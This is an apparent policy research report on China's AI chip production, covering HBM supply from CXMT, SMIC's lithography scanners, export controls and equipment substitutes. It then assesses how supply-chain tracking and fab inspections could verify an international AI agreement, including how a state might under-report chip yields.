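ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, is the main domestic source of HBM. XMC, a smaller company, makes some too. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers buy more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

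The rapid growth in wafers has little effect on the number of Ascend chips in 2026, because there is a five-month lag between wafer and finished chip. Wafers that CXMT started after July will mostly end up in 2027 chips.

CXMT also loses most of its output of HBM3E, a more advanced type. It had begun producing small quantities by August 2026, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. It plans to go ahead with regular production even though only 20 to 30% of the output works, according to Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that mass production is expected to begin at the end of 2026 and that the product's performance is closer to HBM3. It gives yields of 30% for making the dies and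 70% for stacking and packaging them, which multiply to 21%.

Stacking is hard because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. CXMT's HBM3E has eight layers. If every layer has the same chance of success, a 70% yield means about 96% of layers are added without a fault. At that rate, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work.

China's HBM production also depends on foreign machines. CXMT has been unable to buy American equipment since January 2025, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), but it stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024. SemiAnalysis says CXMT can still buy Japanese machines for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers of a stack. US rules restrict the best machines for bonding the layers, but older machines can do the job more slowly without adding much to the cost.

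### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI splits Huawei's likely output for the year by source of memory. The last column of the table converts the packages into H100-equivalents.

| Memory | Chip | Packages | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
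| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 430,000 910Cs are 150,000 more than the 280,000 calculated earlier, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put the HBM smuggled in 2025 into that year's chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. The old stacks can't go into 950DTs, which each need four faster 24 GB stacks. Packages with foreign memory make up 34% of the total but have 43% of the computing power, because the 910C is the stronger chip by this measure.

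The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. The 240,000 950DTs would need almost a million working stacks of at least HBM3 quality. CXMT was still making HBM3E on a trial basis in the autumn, so it would need to have made HBM3 in larger quantities earlier in the year. However, SemiAnalysis had forecast that CXMT would make 2 million stacks of an older type in 2026.

Huawei appears to have designed its prefill chip, the 950PR, around this HBM shortage. CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR, which is slower, in early 2026, so Huawei could use it in the 950PR and save HBM for the 950DT, which had to wait until CXMT made more HBM. As a result, the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

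This is only a partial solution, because a data centre that runs language models also needs chips for decode. SemiAnalysis had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. According to Epoch AI, the memory specifications in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 suggest that Huawei does not plan to use the approach again. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, and without chips like the 950PR, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

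### Scanners already in China

SMIC prints its advanced chips with immersion scanners from ASML, which has 98.7% of the world market for these machines. Nikon of Japan makes nearly all the rest. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners for about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, divided equally between two fabs in Shanghai. That is close to the higher capacity estimates for 2026.

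The Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's newer immersion machines to China but still lets many Chinese fabs import an older model, the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that even some SMIC sites could receive it. Low and colleagues, however, describe SMIC as cut off from new immersion scanners. Both may be right, because the rules treat SMIC's older fabs differently from its advanced ones.

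Another weakness of controls on individual fabs is that a new fab may have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced. The House Select Committee on the CCP gives the example of Huali, a foundry in the Hua Hong group that was preparing a 7 nm line and was not on the Entity List. The committee also says that US officials need Chinese permission to check where a machine has gone, can wait months for a visit, and have a security escort when they get there.

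Scanners also need replacement parts, software updates and repairs. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines using second-hand parts and help from other firms' engineers. Such upgrades let a fab make more 7 nm chips without buying a new scanner, and ASML's sales figures would not show the added capacity.

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban selling immersion scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, and servicing the ones they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

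The Dutch government called the US bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the law would speed up Chinese development of rival machines (Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but a servicing ban would give SMIC a strong reason to accept Chinese scanners it would otherwise reject as inferior.

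### Etching, deposition, inspection and bonding

China has made more progress with other machines. Chinese suppliers won 35% of the country's spending on fab equipment in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. Their share was over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and inspection, and 18% in lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging.

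| Machine | Main foreign sellers | Restrictions on sales to China | Chinese substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | Ban on newer models; older ones allowed at many fabs | Aishengna's first machines, in testing |
| EUV scanners | ASML | Complete ban | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US ban for advanced fabs; Japanese rules have gaps | Naura, AMEC |
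| Inspection and measurement | KLA | US ban for advanced fabs | SiCarrier and others |
| Bonding | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | Mostly none | Naura, since March 2026 |

According to SemiAnalysis, Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US controls about six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the gap to place rush orders. It also says that the two countries do not control re-exports, so a restricted machine can reach China through a third country.

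Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. American Affairs predicts that every new Chinese fab will be able to operate with 50% domestic machines by 2028, even without government support. But a fab missing even one essential machine cannot make advanced chips, so these percentages may make China look more self-sufficient than it is. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, YMTC and a design-software company jointly called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

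Bonding machines are the easiest to import. EV Group of Austria is the leading seller of the whole-wafer bonders that LogicFolding needs, and Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that place individual dies on a wafer. Export controls cover neither type, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this access helps explain why Huawei chose LogicFolding. Machines for some related steps are harder to import. For example, US controls cover Lam's machines for etching through-silicon vias, though not Tokyo Electron's.

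### Chinese immersion scanners

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Aishengna. It was formed in 2023 and took engineers from SMEE, the older state scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners a year.

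DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna has already delivered the first five machines. Potkin's source expected more testing and said the machine was far from matching ASML's. The Chinese machine reportedly makes 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. But there are no public figures for its speed or its overlay, the alignment accuracy that multipatterning depends on.

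Tom's Hardware reports that many of the critical parts come from Japan and that delays in getting them have limited output in 2026. The 2027 plan therefore depends on parts that Japan could still restrict.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers, working under false names, had built it with parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had made no chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

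American Affairs questions how reliable the Reuters report is, but says that about thirty organisations in Huawei's network are working on advanced lithography. Later news confirms that Chinese EUV work is real but far from production. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. The company said 90% of it was local, and the system was three to five years from mass production (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with another method. ASML's production machines use light sources of about 600 watts, so exposing a wafer at 15 watts would take roughly 40 times as long, if nothing else changed.

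China might also have obtained a complete EUV scanner. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed one of its scanners could be operating there, and that ASML denied this. There is no public evidence for the claim.

### When could Chinese scanners be in volume use?

Low and colleagues base their forecast on how long ASML took to get from early machines to large-scale chip production. For EUV, ASML's gaps were 12 and 14 years. Counting from China's 2025 prototype, they estimate that large-scale production with Chinese EUV machines will start between 2037 and 2039. For immersion scanners, their estimates for large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese machines cluster around 2035. They published the forecast a month before the news about Aishengna, but already knew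 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine.

Other experts expect faster progress. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines, as well as EUV machines that would not yet be ready for commercial use. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

The historical comparison is useful because a prototype is weak evidence that a machine can expose good wafers all day. But it rests on one company, whose position differed from China's. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, can take ASML machines apart, and have state funding that doesn't depend on early profits. AI could also speed up simulation and software development, which Low and colleagues call a large source of uncertainty. However, China's makers of lenses, lasers and materials have much less experience than ASML's suppliers. The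 2035 date for immersion scanners is plausible, but the first machines that contribute meaningfully to 7 nm production will probably arrive sooner.

### What could foreign sales reveal about output?

Sales of foreign HBM used to be a good guide to how many AI chips Huawei could make, because they limited the number of 910Cs. This method will stop working around the end of 2026, when Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out. It already misses the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's packages for the year. CXMT's LPDDR sales could not serve as a replacement, because outsiders cannot tell whether that memory goes into AI chips or phones.

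Scanner sales set only a loose upper limit on how many 7 nm-class wafers China can make. Suppose a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. One scanner could then support 3,000 wafers a month, and SMIC would need about 23 scanners to make 70,000 a month. If each wafer needed 60 exposures, it would need 35. Both figures are a small fraction of the 180 machines China imported in four years, most of which print older chips or memory. To estimate output more closely, an outsider would have to know which fab has each scanner and what it prints.

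By the same arithmetic, 20 Chinese scanners running at half the speed could support 30,000 wafers a month at 40 exposures per wafer. If the machines planned for 2027 arrive on time and pass their tests, ASML's sales figures could become misleading as early as 2028, years before Chinese scanners dominate the market.

| Input | What foreign sales reveal | When this stops working |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Maximum number of 910Cs | About the end of 2026 |
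| Immersion scanners | Loose upper limit on advanced wafers | 2028 at the earliest, more likely 2030 to 2035 |
| EUV scanners | No legal sales, so no legal EUV production | Late 2030s, or about 2030 for small numbers of chips |
| Scanner parts and servicing | Whether scanners are still in use | Already incomplete; immediately if a servicing ban takes effect |
| Etching and deposition machines | Rough growth in capacity | About 2028 |
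| Inspection machines | Rough growth in capacity | Probably around 2030 |
| Bonding machines | Very little about Ascend | Not useful before 2030, and Chinese machines already exist |

The dates are rough, especially for inspection machines, where Chinese suppliers have a smaller share than in etching. For bonding machines, sales figures are of limited help. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in the first six months of that year, but no Ascend chip is due to use LogicFolding until 2030, so the machines could be for phone chips, memory or research. EV Group, whose machines matter more to Huawei, is private and publishes no accounts.

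Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, could be a better guide to chip production than any machine. A fab uses some for every exposure, so its purchases rise and fall with output. Resist keeps for months rather than years, which makes a large stockpile impractical. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the types that DUV scanners use, according to Low and colleagues. But fabs use the same kinds of resist for many older chips, so national sales would not show how much went into AI chips. To estimate AI chip output, an outsider would need suppliers to report deliveries to each fab, and would also need to know the number of exposures per wafer and the yield.

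## Does supply-chain tracking still work when a party has its own fabs?

Inspectors can count the chips of a party that makes its own, but only if that party lets them into its factories. Most published designs for international agreements on AI rely on there being few firms that can make advanced AI chips, and so few places to count them. Almost all of these firms are also in countries that cooperate with the United States, which makes counting easier. SMIC is not in such a country, so counting its chips depends on the Chinese government's cooperation.

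### Outside counting and cooperative counting

In outside counting, other countries estimate how many chips a state has from its foreign suppliers' records, without its help. For example, the United States could add up the TSMC dies, Korean memory and finished Nvidia chips sold to Chinese customers. Export controls already produce some of these records, such as the quarterly reports that foundries send to BIS, and trade statistics can add to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes research that uses customs data to find the countries through which restricted chips reach their buyers.

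In cooperative counting, a state that has joined an agreement opens its own fabs, memory factories and packaging plants to inspectors, who record how many wafers go in, how many dies work and how many packages come out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for this, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared data centre.

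| | Outside counting | Cooperative counting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Foreign suppliers and customs data | The state's own factories, checked by inspectors |
| Consent of the state | Not needed | Needed, and the state can withdraw it |
| Nvidia chips sold to China | Covered at the supplier | Covered on arrival |
| TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo | Covered, but with the wrong user and purpose | Covered at packaging plants in China |
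| SMIC dies | Only a loose upper limit | Covered at the fab |

The two methods work best together. If SMIC declared how many wafers a fab had made, for instance, inspectors could compare that number with the amount of photoresist Japanese firms had delivered to the fab.

### What the Sophgo affair tested

Outside counting should have worked best on Sophgo's orders, because a single company in Taiwan made all the dies, recorded every wafer and had to obey US export rules. Even so, Huawei got enough silicon through Sophgo for roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents before a teardown exposed the route.

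TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but not what they were for. Sophgo is a Chinese firm, so the wrong customer name alone would not have distorted an estimate of China's total. But TSMC had apparently accepted that the dies were for a product below the licensing thresholds, so a count of AI chips based on its classification would have left them out.

This was not an entirely fair test of supply-chain tracking, because nobody was running a tracking system at the time. TSMC had no duty to follow its dies through a Chinese packaging plant and into a data centre, whereas inspectors would follow them under the draft treaty. The stricter US rules on foundries since 2025 would also make the same trick harder to repeat. Outside counting failed here because it didn't cover the dies after they left the factory, and governments can partly fix that.

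Supply-chain tracking can't cover SMIC's chips in the same way as chips made at foreign foundries. SMIC's dies can go from a fab in Shanghai to a Chinese packaging plant and then to a Chinese data centre without crossing a border, so no foreign foundry or customs office has a record of them. Sales of foreign machines and materials give only a rough idea of how many dies SMIC could make.

Cooperative counting could cover these dies, because SMIC has to keep the same kind of records as any other foundry to run its fabs. It might also have exposed Sophgo's dies. Inspectors at Chinese packaging plants would have seen far more Ascend 910Bs than SMIC had made dies for, and would have asked where the other dies came from.

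### What published designs assume about chip supply

In an early and influential 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed catching prohibited training runs by having chips regularly save evidence of what they are computing, so that inspectors could later check a sample of the chips. This requires knowing where the chips are. Ansari cites the paper in support of a chip registry, noting that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nm in 2023. That argument depends on the number of fabs, not on their nationality, so it would also cover SMIC's fabs if China agreed to register them.

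Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a similar figure of fewer than 20 fabs for the most advanced AI chips, based partly on TSMC's list of its own factories. They think tracking EUV machines and other critical components would probably make covert chip production infeasible for years, but that success would depend on "whether alternative chip production pathways become viable". SMIC's DUV process is already a working alternative.

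Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance, so Chinese production matters to their plan. They warn that tighter export controls could end up "accelerating China's chip supply". In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and monitoring applies mostly to the American side because China has so little computing power. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, but it becomes less safe as SMIC and Chinese memory makers expand.

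*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight designs, including two other detailed ones from 2025, one by Mauricio Baker and colleagues and one by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It classifies both as tracking chip production, but of the two it lists only Harack's as including fab inspections. By its count, six of the eight designs track production in some form and three include fab inspections. The count of three is probably too low, because the paper's table does not list fab inspections for the draft treaty, whose inspectors would monitor chip factories directly.

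This difference is crucial for SMIC but matters little for TSMC, whose records allied governments can demand. A tracking system without access to SMIC's fabs would have to accept whatever production figures China supplied.

Scher and colleagues address China's position most directly. In their commentary, they list the usual supply-chain bottlenecks and concede that "China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips", but they still call monitoring existing production quite feasible. They list Huawei with Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the companies whose sales records would help to locate chips, and they give Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring.

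Two of their supporting arguments are weaker for chips made in China. They expect sales records to give some protection against secret state projects, because "even classified government programs will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels". But if a Chinese agency buys Huawei chips with dies made by SMIC, the sales records are all in China, and the government running the secret project would control them.

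They also say that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips made on the same process, partly by their large amount of HBM. SMIC does make both kinds on the same process, but the Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM. Inspectors could still recognise it by its many circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The treaty's technical definitions would have to cover such chips explicitly.

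### Are TSMC, three memory firms and ASML enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They consider the second task technically solvable today because the supply chain has four bottlenecks. They don't mention SMIC, Huawei or any Chinese memory maker when describing these bottlenecks. The table compares each bottleneck with the findings on Chinese production from earlier sections.

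| Bottleneck | Chinese production in 2026 |
|---|---|
| TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies | SMIC makes 7 nm-class dies, with capacity estimates from under 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month |
| TSMC dominates advanced packaging | Chinese plants package Ascend chips, though about a quarter of 910Cs failed in early 2025 |
| Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM | CXMT and XMC make some, and the 950PR probably needs none |
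| Only ASML makes EUV machines | SMIC does not use them |

The statements about TSMC and ASML accurately describe the world market, and the one about HBM is nearly accurate. But a count based on these companies would miss almost all of Huawei's current output. If outsiders had tracked every new HBM delivery from the three foreign firms since January 2026, they would miss about 840,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. Those would come from chips with Chinese memory or with foreign memory that reached China before 2026. The other 40,000 or so would come from chips with foreign HBM smuggled in during 2026.

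Outside data on China's AI chips is also limited. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI dataset that covers 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. It links 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole without naming their owners. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei alone made about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. Unless the dataset counts in different units, it must miss a large part of China's stock.

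A broader list of companies would solve part of the problem. It would need to include SMIC's advanced fabs, Hua Hong's new 7 nm line, CXMT, XMC and the plants that package Ascend chips. The list would still be short by the standards of most industries, so Koopmanschap and Barten's point that a small number of sites makes counting practical still holds.

Koopmanschap and Barten's premise is weaker on control. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. The United States has shown that it can cut a customer off from TSMC, but only the Chinese government can order SMIC to stop production. They acknowledge that they do not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

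In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, if all new chips go into monitored facilities, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. If a party can keep making chips outside the count, they have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the hardest of the three tasks, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

### What would China get for opening its fabs?

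Under the draft treaty, a party that allowed monitoring could buy AI chips from other parties, and such sales would normally be approved. China could then get Nvidia chips far better than its own. If it refused to open a factory to monitoring, that factory would have to stop making AI chips. States outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy chips or the machines to make them.

China would get less help with its own chip industry. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of the agreement's governing council. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each could veto any sale. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could use new fabs to build up supplies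 quickly after leaving the agreement.

Beijing could find this bargain hard to accept. It has spent heavily to stop depending on foreign chips, and would now have to let foreign inspectors into the fabs it funded. US officials might also learn from the inspections which machines and parts SMIC lacks, which would help them write better export controls. But if China can buy large numbers of foreign chips legally, it has less need to protect SMIC's AI production.

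China would want similar access in return. The United States and its partners make the great majority of AI chips, and China can see little of TSMC's order books or American data centres. Taiwan complicates this, because TSMC makes most of the chips but Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

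Cooperative counting can start with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could begin monitoring fabs within a year. Ansari reports estimates that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Ansari also warns that the period when chipmaking is concentrated enough for such controls is ending. Each year of Chinese expansion adds factories and chips that inspectors would have to find later.

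### The case that tracking still suffices

An agreement might still work with a poor count of Chinese chips, because there are so few of them. Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects that percentage to fall further in 2027. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits how fast Huawei can catch up.

The chips are also weaker. To get the same computing power, a secret project would need about eight times as many Ascend 950s as average Nvidia chips, along with more electricity and more connections between chips. This would make the project more expensive and harder to hide.

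An effect that Scher and Thiergart describe supports this view: whoever has the most computing power can use any advance in training methods on a larger scale, and so tends to keep the most capable AI. If governments care mainly about who is ahead, they could concentrate on the largest users of chips. A few uncounted Ascend chips would not put China in the lead while American companies were using tens of times as much computing power.

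But this argument holds only if the leaders keep going. An agreement that stops them also removes the lead that made small projects harmless. If every open project has to stop at the same limit, a secret one needs only enough computing power to pass that limit, however small its share of the world's chips.

### Share or absolute quantity?

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from old, undeclared chips depends on the "absolute number of unmonitored chips", not on their share of the total. They are responding to the argument that these chips will hardly matter once new production overtakes them. The same reasoning applies to chips from a domestic fab.

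Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the limit applies to the total over the whole run. The time that a group of chips needs to reach it is

time = limit / (H100-equivalents × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilisation)

The draft treaty puts the peak speed of an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves), 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in just under three days and reach 10^26, a hundred times the limit, in about ten months.

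Ten thousand H100-equivalents are about 1% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. They equal roughly 20,000 Ascend 950s, or 33 full-size supernodes of the older 910C. At the yields used earlier, SMIC would need about 1,100 wafers to make the logic dies for the 950s, including dies lost in packaging. That is about half a day's production at the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity, or about a day and a half's at the lower one.

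The table gives the times for other quantities and limits, again at 40% utilisation.

| Unmonitored H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Time to 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 11% | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Huawei's immature software might cut utilisation to 20%, but 10,000 H100-equivalents would still pass 10^24 FLOP in six days. Scher and colleagues' table gives 1.2 days because they assume 50% utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic.

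The choice of limit matters much more. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal with a ban at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. At 10^27, a secret project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years, by which time many of its chips would probably have failed or become obsolete. The argument from China's small share is therefore fairly strong if the limit is high but weak if it is low. However, the two proposals with the high limit also require licences for computing clusters above a certain speed, equivalent to about 100 H100s in one and 1,000 in the other, so 10,000 uncounted H100-equivalents could still mean a serious violation.

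Passing 10^24 FLOP would break the draft treaty but would not by itself create a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform in nine days. A secret project would probably have to run for months to get far beyond what was already possible when the agreement began, which would give other countries more time to discover it.

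Better training methods would shorten this time. Scher and Thiergart and the draft treaty both cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and 10,000 H100-equivalents could train it in 11 days instead of ten months. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly for this reason. If those restrictions failed, a number of missing chips that was tolerable at first would become dangerous.

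Scher and Thiergart suggest also judging verification by whether it makes violations much harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. All of Huawei's 2026 output could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 48 minutes. If inspectors monitored all but 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same run on the unmonitored chips would take 88 times as long. This almost meets the standard, but the delay is of little use because the original run is so short that even the slower one would take only three days.

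The same arithmetic applies to the United States. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, 23 times the figure in the Huawei example. Even if every American chip came from a factory that allied governments could audit, China would have at least as much reason to worry about errors in the American count as the United States would about errors in the Chinese count.

### How accurate would the count have to be?

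To notice 10,000 missing H100-equivalents, inspectors would need to know Huawei's annual output to within about 1%. Outside estimates are much less precise. Published figures for SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three, and analysts have to guess its yields. A 10% error in estimating Huawei's output would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit in about eight hours.

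Cooperative counting could be accurate enough, but not if it counted only wafers. Making a million Ascend 950s takes about 40,000 wafers at a 35% yield, before packaging losses. If the true yield were 36%, the same wafers would produce 57,000 more working dies, enough for about 29,000 more packages, or 14,000 H100-equivalents. A difference of one percentage point in yield therefore amounts to more than the quantity in the example.

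Inspectors could avoid most of this uncertainty by recording the serial number of each finished package and following it to its data centre. They would still need test results for each wafer, to check that all the working dies had gone into those packages, and an inventory of old stock at the start. The draft treaty gives parties 120 days to declare their existing clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and requires an updated register at least every 90 days. For Huawei, a list of finished chips would leave out any TSMC dies and HBM still in storage, which it could later turn into more Ascends.

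## Could a state hide part of its own chip production?

A state that opened its fabs to inspectors could still hide some of its chips, most easily by reporting a lower yield than it achieves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers three routes to undeclared production: a declared fab could under-report its output, a declared fab could contain undeclared machines, or the whole fab could be undeclared. A state could also store chips before an agreement begins and leave them out of its first declaration.

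Most of the checks in the table come from Baker, who adapted them from nuclear inspections.

| Route | Main checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting at a declared fab | Sensors on machines, records of materials, inspection of everything that leaves | Inspectors may not know the true yield |
| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Visits, comparison of the building with its plans, suppliers' sales records | The same machines make AI chips and other chips |
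| Undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections | A building's purpose is harder to see than the building |
| Chips stored in advance | Opening declaration, sales records, inspections | Outsiders don't know how large the stock was |

Employees could expose any of the four. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews could help test claims about chip production. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors talk to staff regularly and in person, because a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors. A state could also limit how many people know about the deception, which is easier for a false yield figure than for a secret fab.

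### A false yield figure

Baker proposes three checks on a declared fab's output. Sensors on the machines would record how much they process. Purchase records would show whether the fab bought more materials than its declared output needs. Inspectors at the exits would check everything that leaves, a method called perimeter portal continuous monitoring.

The first two checks work well against a fab that processes 50,000 wafers and declares 40,000. Processing the extra 10,000 takes blank wafers, photoresist and machine time. But these checks can't detect a false yield figure, because a wafer takes the same materials and exposures however many of its dies work.

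Suppose a fab processes 40,000 wafers in a year, each with 143 Ascend 950 dies, and 35% of the dies work, but the fab tells inspectors that only 30% do.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Dies, working or not | 5,720,000 | 5,720,000 |
| Working dies | 1,716,000 | 2,002,000 |
| Scrapped dies | 4,004,000 | 3,718,000 |

The difference is 286,000 working dies, enough for 143,000 packages with two dies each. If three quarters of the packages worked after assembly, the state would have about 107,000 undeclared chips, or 54,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours.

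The lie would be believable, because outside estimates of SMIC's yield differ by much more than five percentage points. Yields also tend to rise as a process matures, so a fab that declared its yield honestly in the first year could build up a hidden stock of chips later by not reporting improvements.

Inspectors could narrow the gap by counting faulty dies as well as working ones, since every die on a wafer must end up in a product or in the scrap. In the example, the fab would declare about 100 scrapped dies per wafer, but only 93 would be faulty. If the fab had already removed the extra working dies, its scrap would be 286,000 dies short. If it had left them in the scrap, about one in 14 of the supposedly faulty dies would work, and inspectors who re-tested 41 scrapped dies chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked.

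Re-testing is less conclusive than this suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as working. A die that is slightly too slow for a commercial product, or has too many faulty cores, could still be useful in a secret data centre. Inspectors could avoid this judgement by watching the fab destroy all its scrap. They would also have to watch it destroy wafers that break during processing, or the fab could blame missing dies on breakages.

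Inspectors could also choose wafers at random and watch the fab test them. If yields varied only by chance, seven wafers would be enough to tell a 30% yield from a 35% yield, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. In practice, some wafers are much better than others. If yields typically varied by another 10 percentage points from wafer to wafer, inspectors would need about 50. That is still a tiny fraction of 40,000 wafers, although they would have to spread the tests over the year to follow changes in yield.

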